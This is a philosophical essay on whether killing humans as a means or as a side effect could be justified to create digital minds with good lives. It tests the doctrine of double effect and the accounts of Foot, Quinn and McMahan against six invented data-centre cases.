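# Harming humans as a means or as a side effect of producing digital welfare

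## What is the conflict, and what are the ways in which humans could be harmed?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of in a brain. Nobody has yet shown that one exists. If such minds come to exist and have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them, some might get far more well-being than a human can from the same amount of energy or money. Humans and digital minds could then want the same resources, and some humans might lose their property or their lives as a result of giving digital minds good lives. Moral philosophers have long argued about cases in which a few people lose so that others gain more. Many of them think it is harder to justify harming someone as a means to a benefit than harming someone as a side effect of producing it. The question here is whether that view still holds when the benefit goes to digital minds, and which human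 losses it would excuse.

### Digital minds and cheap welfare

Much of the discussion starts from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which defines a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" and lists nine ways a digital mind might become one. Some depend on a particular theory of what well-being is. Copying, cost of living and subjective speed depend less on any one theory.

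Copying is the simplest way for digital minds to gain a large moral claim. Anyone with spare hardware can duplicate software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. The moral claim would come from their numbers, even if no single copy were happier than a human being. Shulman and Bostrom support this with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that although a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, a population millions of times larger is not.

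The cost of living matters because a digital mind needs no housing or transport and does not fall ill or age. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware that supports such a mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human body. They give a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, which in a shortage would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds.

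Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds. On their account, a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year has gained a thousand years of life. But running faster takes more hardware, and at modest speeds the cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed. Speed therefore matters mainly because it lets one individual keep turning resources into more life long after a human would have stopped benefiting, and less because it makes each year of experience cheaper.

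In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much total well-being as possible, seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", and Nozick took this as an embarrassment for the theory. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" because they thought Nozick's term pejorative. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* treats the new name as an attempt to make the monster more palatable. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone complies, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once humans are no longer useful.

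Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, conflict with this. Shulman and Bostrom report that such theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as supererogatory (good but optional) and redistributing other people's as impermissible. On these views, a human may keep her house and savings, and it would be wrong for someone to take them from her for the sake of digital minds.

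That protection covers only what people own, and much of what humans live on belongs to no one in particular. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if nobody's rights are violated, digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources, which would shrink the share that humans could defensibly claim. For example, if rapidly multiplying minds have an equal claim to a universal basic income, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. A payment that aimed at equal benefit would go mostly to the minds, since the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that leaves humans a small share of a vastly larger economy. A rule about possessions also doesn't settle what to think when the minds take nothing from anyone but their activity still kills people.

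Researchers now treat digital minds as a real possibility but are very uncertain about when and how they might arrive. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 50% that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably over-represents people who find the topic important. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. That doubt is about very large individual capacities, so it does not rule out a large total from many copies. When asked to assume that the first digital mind is created by 2040, the same experts gave median estimates implying that all digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within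 five years of the first.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. But he counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals and personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He also thinks a shortage of computing power is unlikely to limit their number. If he is right, competition with humans over scarce hardware is not the most likely early form of the conflict.

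Philosophers have started to write about the conflict. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, uses AI utility monsters to challenge ethical systems that add up benefits across individuals. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) holds that human interests should take precedence whenever they conflict with those of possibly conscious AI systems.

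### Side constraints, means and side effects

Most philosophical work on harming some people to benefit others uses small invented cases. This report returns often to two of them, which both appear in the lectures of the moral philosopher F. M. Kamm, whose principles later sections examine. In Transplant, as *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013) describes it, a doctor could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five dying patients. An act consequentialist, who thinks it always right to bring about the greater good, should approve, since five survivors are a greater good than one, but almost everyone else is appalled.

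Nonconsequentialists explain the recoil by a side constraint on harming people who threaten nobody. As Kamm uses the term, a side constraint has priority over producing the greater good, so we may pursue that good only in ways that respect the constraint. This is stronger than a consideration that merely weighs against the greater good. The two readings give the same answer about Transplant, where five lives are at stake, but they give different answers as the numbers grow. An ordinary consideration is outweighed once enough good is at stake, and digital minds could make that much good possible.

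The constraint cannot forbid every killing that serves a greater good, as a case Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 shows. In Trolley, a driver whose brakes have failed is heading towards five people on the track. He can steer onto a side track, where the trolley will kill one person. Many people who condemn the doctor think it is permissible for the driver to turn. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the moral difference between them must depend on something other than the numbers.

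One possible difference is the victim's role. The doctor needs the healthy patient's organs, whereas the driver does not need the man on the side track, because the five would have been just as safe if that track had been empty. A person is harmed as a means when their involvement, or the harm itself, helps bring about the agent's goal. Harm is a side effect when the agent foresees it but it does not help bring about the goal.

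This does not yet give a rule. Foot herself described a doctor who can save five patients only by using a gas that will also kill a bystander who cannot be moved. The bystander's death is a side effect, as in Trolley, yet using the gas seems wrong. Kamm adds a case in which a driver stops the trolley with a bomb and a piece of the bomb kills someone nearby, which also seems wrong to her. Anyone who thinks harmful side effects are easier to justify than harms used as a means has to explain why these side effects are not.

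Foot thought the answer depended on who was acting. Her driver will kill five people if he does not turn, so he is choosing between killing more and killing fewer. The surgeon who does not act lets five people die but does not kill them. Judith Thomson came to agree in 2008 and concluded that a bystander may not turn the trolley. If that is correct, someone deciding whether to create or run digital minds may not kill humans for the minds' sake, even as a side effect, because declining to create or run them kills nobody.

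Kamm is unconvinced. She imagines a driver who can save the five only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, where his weight will stop it. This driver too will kill five if he does nothing, yet toppling the man seems as bad as Transplant. So the way in which a death comes about must matter, whoever causes it. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 on this claim that the six cases below bear.

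### Six cases

The six cases are invented for this reference, though Scan is close to Transplant and Coolant is close to Foot's gas case. They are deliberately artificial. Kamm compares such cases to scientific experiments, which hold most things fixed so that competing principles lead to different conclusions.

An operator runs a data centre beside a small settlement. It can create a million digital minds that will have good lives, but if it does so, ten residents will die. If it holds back, the residents will live and the minds will never exist. The residents have threatened nobody and have not agreed to be harmed. In every version of the case, the operator knows all this beforehand and has no safer way to create the minds; the versions differ only in how the deaths come about.

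- Scan: the operator scans the brains of ten residents, which kills them, and builds the minds from the scans.
- Seizure: ten residents have stored power of their own to heat their homes through the winter. The operator takes it to run the minds, and the ten freeze.
- Clearance: the settlement and the data centre draw on a common power supply that nobody owns and that cannot support both. The operator kills ten residents so that they stop drawing on it.
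- Coolant: the operator must release a gas to cool the hardware before any mind can run, and the gas kills ten residents directly.
- Heat: the minds run, and the waste heat from their own computation kills ten residents.
- Vacancy: running the minds will kill ten residents as a side effect. The common supply could not have kept the minds running with the ten still drawing on it, and the operator proceeds only because, once they are dead, it can.

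Two assumptions apply to all six cases. The first is that the minds' welfare counts morally. Some people would deny this, and others would accept it but always put human interests first, in which case all six acts are wrong and it makes no difference how the harm comes about. The assumption also covers good lives that would otherwise never have begun. On a strict person-affecting view, which recognises duties only to people who already exist, creating the million minds would be no moral gain. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject that view, since it would also leave us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

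The second assumption is that the residents' losses are harms. This needs explaining in Scan because Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that a human could survive as an emulation of their own brain. If the ten residents woke up as emulations in the data centre, the operator might not have killed them. So in Scan the operator uses the scans only as a pattern for new minds, and none of those minds continues the life of a resident.

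In all six cases, the operator gives a million minds that were in no danger lives they would not otherwise have had, whereas the driver in Trolley rescues five people from danger. Someone who thinks that rescuing people can justify a killing but creating new happiness cannot will be stricter about all six cases than about Trolley.

Two facts about each case do most of the sorting.

| Case | Do the minds depend on the ten or their goods? | Do the deaths themselves help the minds? |
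|---|---|---|
| Scan | Yes, on their brains | No |
| Seizure | Yes, on their stored power | No |
| Clearance | No | Yes, by freeing common power |
| Coolant | No | No |
| Heat | No | No |
| Vacancy | No | Yes, by freeing common power |

Scan is the clearest case of harm as a means, although the deaths themselves contribute nothing, since a resident who survived the scanner would have been just as useful. In Seizure, the operator needs the batteries but not their owners, so whether the ten are harmed as a means depends on whether using what someone owns is a way of using that person. In Clearance, the operator kills the residents because they are in the way, and would have been glad to find the settlement empty.

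Coolant and Heat are both side-effect cases, but the deaths have different causes. The gas in Coolant is released as a preliminary step, before any digital welfare exists, while the heat comes from the computation that produces the welfare. Vacancy has the same entries in the table as Clearance, but its operator does not kill people in order to free the power. The deaths are a by-product of running the minds, though the operator counts on them to help keep the minds running. Vacancy therefore does not fit neatly under either definition.

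## What does the doctrine of double effect permit?

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to state the difference between Transplant and Trolley as a rule. On this view, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose, whether for its own sake or as a means. If the doctrine is right, an operator who wants to create a million digital minds could justify some of the six ways of losing ten residents more easily than others.

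### From self-defence to four conditions

Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill an attacker even to save his own life. Aquinas, in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker might save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save himself, he has done nothing unlawful. Aquinas added that the defender may not use more force than he needs, and may not intend to kill unless he holds public authority, as a soldier does.

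Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), Mangan discusses Vicente Alonso's rival reading, on which Aquinas forbade killing an attacker as an end in itself but allowed it as a means of defence. A rule that forbade only killing as an end would not help here, because none of the six operators wants the residents dead for its own sake. Mangan answers that Aquinas lets officials intend a criminal's death for the common good. That death is intended as a means, so Aquinas's word "intend" must cover means as well as ends. In *Double-Effect Reasoning* (1998), Kaczor agrees with those who think the doctrine changed in character between Aquinas and the later manuals of moral theology.

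In the modern form that Mangan gives, a person may do something that she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The phrase "the act in itself" is unclear. Roughley points out in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that if it meant only the agent's bodily movements, every act would count as neutral, since moving a finger always is. He takes it to mean the act as the agent intends it. On that reading, running a computer is neutral and stealing a battery is not, although the operator might do either by pressing a button.

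The doctrine doesn't excuse every unintended death, because it also requires a proportionately grave reason for causing it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They didn't intend the deaths, but earning a living doesn't justify killing customers, and Foot says that defenders of the doctrine can, like everyone else, call the merchants murderers.

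### The six cases

Clearance fails the doctrine's test most clearly. The operator kills the residents to free the power they use, and so intends their deaths as a means. The seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal complained that Jesuits could make almost any act permissible by redirecting their intention, and the operator might likewise claim to be aiming only at the power. Foot's paper suggests a way to check such a claim by comparing the driver in Trolley with a judge who can prevent a massacre by rioters only by framing and executing an innocent man. The driver would not go on to kill the man on the side track if he survived by finding a foothold on the tunnel wall, but the judge would have to find another way to kill the innocent man if he proved hard to hang. The operator would also have to kill any resident who survived, because that resident would go on using power.

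In Coolant and Heat, the operator is in the same position as the driver. The deaths contribute nothing to the minds' welfare, which would be the same if all ten residents were away. Releasing a cooling gas and running a computer are also neutral acts, so the doctrine permits both if the good is great enough to justify ten deaths. Foot warned, however, that the driver's choice seems acceptable partly because his victim might survive. This reason doesn't apply to the operator, who knows that ten people will die.

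Another wording of the conditions might separate Coolant from Heat, but only if taken literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version from the New Catholic Encyclopedia in which the good effect must follow from the act at least as immediately as the bad one. Coolant would fail this test because the gas kills the residents directly but benefits the minds only by cooling the hardware they will run on. Heat would pass because the same computation produces the welfare and the heat. But the New Catholic Encyclopedia explains the requirement as meaning that the good must not come about through the bad effect, which Coolant also satisfies.

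The deaths in Scan contribute nothing to the operator's plan, so on Foot's comparison they look like side effects. Scan fails the doctrine's condition on intention only if destroying someone's brain is so close to killing them that nobody can intend one without the other. Most defenders of the doctrine would want to say this, and whether they can is the subject of the next section.

Whether the doctrine permits Seizure depends on whether taking the residents' power is wrong in itself. If it is theft, the doctrine forbids it regardless of the deaths. The operator then could not excuse the deaths as unintended either, because Aquinas holds that someone who causes a death while doing something unlawful is guilty of that death.

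Aquinas allows an exception for need. In *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need?*, he holds that a person in urgent danger may take what he needs from someone else, for himself or for a neighbour in the same danger, and that this is not properly theft. An operator trying to keep existing digital minds alive might appeal to this exception, but the minds in Seizure do not exist yet, so they are in no danger. The residents also need the power to survive the winter, and *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) defends the exception only for property that the owner does not need herself. If the operator had a right to the power, for instance because the residents had agreed that the operator could recall it in a shortage, taking it would be lawful, and the freezing would be a side effect to weigh against the good, like the deaths in Heat.

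Whether Vacancy fails depends on how we read the condition about means. Roughley imagines a bomber who attacks a munitions depot, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders only because the children die. If the condition were about causation, the bombing would be wrong because the deaths ended the war, but would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Roughley finds this absurd and concludes that the condition must be about the agent's plan, in which case it adds nothing to the condition about intention. On the causal reading, Vacancy fails because the deaths help to keep the minds running. On Roughley's reading, it fails only if an operator who counts on the deaths thereby intends them. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is meant to answer whether the operator does.

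Versions of the doctrine differ on how much it matters that a case fails. In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on killing innocent people as a means is absolute, so no number of digital minds could make Clearance permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a secular version, on which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, describes this as a threshold of good at which an act becomes permissible even if the agent intends the harm.

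Digital minds pose an unusual problem for the secular version. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand good new lives would justify one side-effect death and that a hundred thousand would justify one intended death. Heat would then need ten thousand minds and Clearance would need a million, which is exactly the number in the case. If the threshold were higher, the operator could make more copies. So a secular defender who wants to rule out Clearance has to set the threshold higher than copying could ever reach, which makes the view hard to distinguish from the absolute one.

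### Foot's gas

The first serious objection is that the doctrine permits too much. Foot's gas case meets all four conditions. Releasing the gas is neutral in itself, the doctor intends to cure the patients, the bystander's death is not the means of curing them, and if saving five lives justifies one death in Trolley, it should do so here. Yet Foot thought the doctor may not use the gas, and Kamm agrees. Coolant has the same structure, so meeting the four conditions is weak evidence that it is permissible. It may be harder to justify than the gas case, since Foot's patients will die without the gas, whereas the million minds are in no danger.

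A defender can reply that the doctrine was never meant to show that an act is permissible. Foot defines it as the view that we may *sometimes* bring about as a side effect what we may not aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a common mistake to think that a harm is permissible just because the agent foresaw it without intending it. If we accept this reply, the gas case is no counterexample. The doctrine still counts against Clearance, and we need some other principle to judge Coolant. But we then need some other principle to judge Heat as well, so the operator can no longer argue that ten deaths are acceptable because nobody was aiming at them.

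Foot's alternative to the doctrine of double effect distinguishes injuring people from failing to help them. In one of her examples, a hospital has a single large dose of a scarce drug, and one patient needs all of it while five others need a fifth each. The doctors may give it to the five and let the one die, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body. The doctrine explains the difference by saying that only the doctors who make the serum aim at a death, while Foot says that only they injure anyone.

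The two explanations differ about the data centre. Suppose an operator owns a supply of power that will keep either ten residents or a million existing minds alive, and gives it to the minds. That is like sharing out the drug. In Heat, by contrast, the operator's machines kill people who would otherwise have been safe. Neither operator aims at a death, so the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to treat them differently, but on Foot's view withholding the power is much easier to justify than releasing the heat. On her view, the gas is wrong for the same reason as the heat.

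Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, doubts that side-effect killings are easy to justify even in familiar cases. He thinks driving over someone trapped on the road would be about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a trolley, even if it were the only way to reach five drowning people. He suspects that we excuse side effects partly because the good we do is more vivid to us than the harm. Acts that risk a harm as a side effect are also less likely, in real life, to cause it than acts that aim at it. This lower likelihood doesn't excuse the operator in Heat, where the ten deaths are certain.

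### Does a bad intention make an act wrong?

The opposite objection is that the doctrine forbids too much. In Kamm's Bad Man Trolley case, the driver turns away from the five only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. Kamm thinks the driver may still turn. In a similar version of Heat, an operator who cares nothing for digital minds starts the computation out of hatred for the residents. The machines, the million good lives and the ten deaths are the same as before, but the four conditions forbid this operator to start a computation that they may allow a kinder operator to start.

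Judith Thomson, in a passage that Frugé quotes, imagines a patient who is in terrible pain and would be better off dead. The only doctor available either would inject a lethal dose of painkiller in order to cause death or cannot work out what she intends. According to the doctrine, the doctor may not give the injection, and the patient must go on suffering. Thomson rejected this result and concluded that the doctor's intention has no bearing on whether she may act. James Rachels argued that the doctrine confuses judging an act with judging the character of the person who does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon holds that a bad intention can show what is wrong with someone's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. On these views, the hateful operator is a bad person but may be acting permissibly.

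Thomson's example differs from the data centre case because her patient gains from the injection, while the residents gain nothing. Frugé's paper describes a closer case, in which two pilots bomb the same munitions factory. The bombing will shorten a war and save many lives, but both pilots know it will also kill civilians nearby. Only one of them wants the civilians dead. It seems strange that whether the mission is permissible should depend on which pilot is flying.

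Nye considers the argument that morality can only tell us to do what we can choose to do, and that we cannot choose our intentions. Jeff McMahan and Ralph Wedgwood have replied to versions of this argument, and Nye does not rest his case on it. Instead, he supposes that we could choose our intentions. In his example, you are about to save five drowning swimmers instead of one other, who is your rival. A group of mind-readers promises to rescue an extra child if you do this partly with the intention that your rival die. Your rival will drown whether or not you accept. Nye thinks it would be monstrous to refuse, because you would be putting the purity of your own heart above a child's life. If he is right, intending a death is in itself far less serious than the wrong of killing someone as a means.

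William FitzPatrick's reply keeps much of the doctrine. As Frugé presents it, whether an act is permissible depends on whether it has a good enough justification that someone could act on without intending harm, whatever the actual agent intends. The Bad Man may turn the trolley, because a decent driver could turn it to save the five. The hateful operator may run the computation in Heat if a decent operator could. Killing the residents in Clearance is still impermissible, because the only case for it is that their deaths would free the power, and nobody could act on that without intending the deaths.

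Frugé objects that this version leads to a contradiction. If an act is permissible because someone could do it with a good intention, then by the same reasoning it should be impermissible if someone could do it with a bad one. The factory bombing could be done with either, so it would be both permissible and impermissible. Frugé sees no reason to give possible good intentions priority over possible bad ones.

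The contradiction arises only if FitzPatrick accepts the second half of that reasoning, and he has grounds for rejecting it. An act passes his test if it has one good justification. A bad reason for turning the trolley does not cancel the good one, just as a bad argument for a true conclusion does not make the conclusion false. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it also makes intention much less important. The objection to Clearance is now that every available justification for it depends on the residents' deaths.

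Nye drops intention altogether. In his version, benefits to some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, if they in fact come at the expense of others. But the fact that a harm does some good is not a further reason against causing it. Nye shows why with a choice between saving two swimmers and saving one. If the one drowns, doctors will use his organs to save three other patients. It would be absurd if the three extra survivors made it wrong to save the two. For Nye, the two swimmers' survival still counts in favour of saving them, even if the three patients' survival does not. This also resolves much of Roughley's worry about the bomber, because a good result that comes through the children's deaths never counts against the bombing.

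In Clearance, Nye's version leaves the operator with almost no justification, since all the digital welfare depends on harming the residents. In Heat, the welfare counts in full, though Nye's doubts about side-effect killing suggest that it might still not be enough to justify the deaths. Vacancy falls in between, because the welfare the minds would have had without the freed power counts in full, while the rest is suspect whether or not the operator intended anyone to die.

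### Whose intention counts?

If permissibility depends on actual intentions, it is unclear whose intentions matter in an organisation. A board might approve the data centre for the sake of the minds, while the manager who switches it on hopes that the residents will die. Software that allocates power might have no intentions. If it killed the residents to free their power, nobody would have intended those particular deaths, and an organisation could avoid the doctrine's prohibition by automating Clearance.

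An example from Nye suggests that this should not work. You see a man about to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, and you could shout a warning. Nye thinks it would be wrong to keep quiet, and equally wrong if the man were a robot or a giant robotic vacuum cleaner. People who install an allocation system knowing that it will free power by killing residents are at least as involved as the silent bystander. Under FitzPatrick's or Nye's version of the doctrine, investigators could ask whether the benefits used to justify the allocation depend on the residents' deaths, without having to work out what the board, the manager or the software intended.

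## Is the harm intended if only the resources are wanted?

The operator in Scan wants a record of ten brains, and the ten deaths don't serve that purpose. To condemn Scan as an intended killing, a defender of the doctrine of double effect must show that the operator intends the deaths as well as the scans. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms seem too closely connected to what an agent wants for the agent to deny intending them, but it is hard to say how close the connection must be.

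The operator in Seizure has a better excuse, because it wanted the residents' power and would have been pleased if a mild winter had kept them alive.

### What does a terror bomber need?

Defenders of the doctrine often compare two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will surrender, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Only the terror bomber seems to intend the deaths. But Fischer, Ravizza and Copp's *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993) recounts the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they then came back to life.

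McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the idea behind this argument the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends as a means only what she believes is the minimum necessary for her goal. Hardly anyone's death is necessary for anything. Even a man who kills his uncle for an inheritance only needs the right people to believe the uncle is dead. McMahan concludes that if the narrow conception is correct, the traditional doctrine condemns almost nothing.

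The narrow conception provides an excuse even in Clearance, which seemed the most obvious intended killing of the six cases. The operator needs only that the ten residents stop using power, and a coma that lasted as long as the minds ran would achieve that. So the operator can say that it intended only to end their power use, and that their deaths were a side effect of the method.

### How close is close enough?

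Most people would find that excuse absurd. In a similar example from Foot, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. The explorers might say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this, but would struggle to explain where to draw the line.

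A causal test draws the line between intended harm and side effects in the wrong place. In a craniotomy, a surgeon saves a woman in labour by crushing the skull of the foetus stuck in her birth canal. In a hysterectomy, a surgeon saves a pregnant woman by removing her cancerous womb, which also kills the foetus. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect traditionally forbid the first operation as an intended killing and allow the second. Roughley points out that a causal connection between what the surgeon intends and the death cannot explain this difference, because both operations involve one. At the data centre, a causal test would rule out Heat as well as Scan, since running the minds kills the residents just as surely as scanning the residents does.

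Roughley thinks a conceptual test does no better, because crushing a skull does not by definition mean killing someone. Scan might escape this test too. If a person could survive as an emulation of their own brain, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, destroying a brain would not by definition mean killing anyone.

William FitzPatrick proposes that an agent intends a harm if what she intends constitutes the harm rather than merely causes it. For example, blowing the man in the cave to pieces seems to be the same event as killing him. Nye objects that this does not cover the cases that matter most. A man pushed in front of a trolley to stop it might die hours later in hospital, so his death is a different event from the collision. At the data centre, FitzPatrick's proposal might explain what is wrong with Scan, but it would not explain what is wrong with Seizure, where the residents freeze some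 time after they lose power.

McMahan gives a reason to doubt that any test of closeness will satisfy the doctrine's traditional defenders. Suppose that someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that the defender may fire, because he intends only to stop the attacker, not to kill him. But burning a man to death is about as close to stopping him as bombing civilians is to making them seem dead. A test loose enough to rule out the terror bombing will probably rule out the self-defence too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

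### Quinn's direct agency

To try to avoid the problem, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version of the doctrine based on whether the agent intends to affect someone in a way that will in fact harm them. The agent need not intend the harm itself, or something very close to it.

Quinn calls an agent's harmful conduct direct if the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose "precisely by way of their being so ...", and the harm comes to them at least partly from that involvement. His conduct is indirect if he intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or if what he intends for them does not contribute to the harm. Quinn claims that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, not that it is always wrong.

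On this definition, the terror bomber can no longer defend himself by saying that he needed the civilians only to appear dead. He intends his bombs to explode on them, which serves his purpose and kills them. The tactical bomber doesn't need the civilians for his purpose. The definition also deals with craniotomy. As Pruss explains in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness* (2020), Quinn thought it implausible that a surgeon could defend the operation by saying that she intended only to make the head smaller. For Quinn, it is enough that she intends to crush the skull and that this kills the foetus.

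An agent can also harm people directly by withholding help. In one of Quinn's pairs of cases, doctors lack the resources to treat everyone with a dangerous new disease. If they treat only the patients who are easiest to cure, they harm the others indirectly. If they instead leave the patients who are harder to cure untreated to learn from watching the disease progress, they harm those patients directly, because they are using them.

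Scan is a case of direct agency. The operator puts the ten residents in the scanner to learn something from their brains, and the scanner kills them. Clearance is also direct, because the operator acts on the residents to make them stop using power, and this kills them. In Heat and Coolant, the operator intends nothing for the residents, so its agency is indirect. Whether Seizure is direct depends on whether taking what people own counts as involving them.

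### Does Quinn avoid the problem?

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp argue that the problem of closeness recurs in a different form under Quinn's definition. In one example, Jack wants to talk to Mary alone in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. By Quinn's definition, this is direct agency, because Jack deliberately got Sam to leave, Sam's leaving helped him, and Sam died as a result. But Fischer and colleagues think Jack is more like the tactical bomber, because he was not aiming at any harm.

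Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the same feature of the victim's involvement that helped the agent. Jack was helped by Sam's absence from the library, but Sam was killed by the trip to the coffeehouse. Fischer and colleagues answer that this stricter reading would also excuse the terror bomber, who benefits from the civilians seeming dead, not from the blast that kills them. It would also excuse the operator in Scan, who benefits from information about the residents' brains, while the residents die from the damage done in collecting it.

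It may be better to keep the looser reading and accept that it counts what Jack does as direct agency. This does not seem a serious mistake. Jack sends a man to his death because he wants him out of the room, which is not very different from what the operator does in Clearance.

The word "involve" causes more trouble. In an example Quinn attributes to David Lewis, a bomber knows that the enemy's leaders will surrender when they see his bombs explode over a city, an instant before the blast kills anyone. Quinn says this bomber still involves the civilians in something, because he explodes bombs over them. Fischer and colleagues change the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders during the plane's final approach, after which nothing can stop the bombs from falling. The illusion does not involve the civilians, so this bomber's agency seems indirect, yet his act is no easier to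 justify. If the definition depends this much on what counts as involvement, it cannot settle Seizure without further argument.

Fischer and colleagues also deny that direct agency is always harder to justify. Suppose a bomb in a box is about to destroy some valuable library books. We ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry the box away, and the bomb kills her. In another version, we carry the box to the table where Mary is working and leave it there, and the bomb kills her. We use Mary only in the first version, but the second seems just as bad.

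*Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless, 2014) keeps Quinn's distinction but limits when it applies. The agent must foresee the harm, the good must be impossible unless somebody is harmed, and a lesser harm must not be enough. These limits exclude both bomb cases, because a robot could have fetched the box in the first, and we could have warned Mary or put the bomb somewhere else in the second. They do not exclude any of the six data-centre cases, because the operator foresees the deaths and has no safer way to create the minds.

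### Permissible direct agency

Another objection is that Quinn's definition covers many acts that seem permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades involves himself in something because it will help them, and it kills him. Someone who kills an attacker with overwhelming force also seems to harm him directly. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally explained why such acts are permissible by calling the deaths side effects. If Quinn is right, they need another explanation. McMahan adds the example of jury duty, where a court restricts a juror's freedom in order to make use of her, and nobody thinks this needs a special excuse.

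Quinn answers cases like jury duty by saying that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would violate one of the victim's rights anyway. A summons violates no right, so it doesn't matter that the court is using the juror. The residents presumably all have a right that the operator not kill them, so this answer would not help the operator in Scan or Clearance.

McMahan argues that the restriction to rights excuses too much. In his example, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that a one-in-a-million bolt of lightning will kill the uncle, and it does. The request violates no right, but making it in this hope is surely worse than making it because the seats are getting wet. McMahan also describes a passer-by who withholds first aid from an accident victim so that the victim's organs can save two of the passer-by's friends. Even if the victim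 had no right to her help, she seems to wrong him in a way she would not have if she had held back for fear of infection.

McMahan therefore revises the definition. An act counts as potentially harmful direct agency if the agent strictly intends to affect someone in a way that meets one of three descriptions:

- The effect is itself bad for that person.
- The agent believes that the same effect, described differently, is bad for that person.
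- The agent believes that, in the circumstances, the effect is enough to cause that person significant harm, or to make such harm very likely.

McMahan's definition depends on what the agent intends to do, not on what the act causes. So a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital by mistake still counts as a direct agent, although Fischer and colleagues argue that he doesn't under Quinn's definition.

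McMahan does not need the restriction to rights, because he lists facts that can cancel the special objection to direct agency. The victim may have consented, which would cover the soldier who chose to fall on the grenade. The victim may have a duty to do what the agent intends for them, like the juror, or may not be innocent, like the attacker. McMahan accepts that the person with the flame-thrower harms his attacker directly, but says he may do so because the attacker is guilty.

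None of these facts justifies what the operator does. The residents have not consented and have threatened nobody. They might have a duty to share power with digital minds, but it would be strange if they had a duty to enter the scanner in Scan or to die in Clearance. The objection that Quinn's account covers some permissible acts is therefore a weak defence of the operator in either case.

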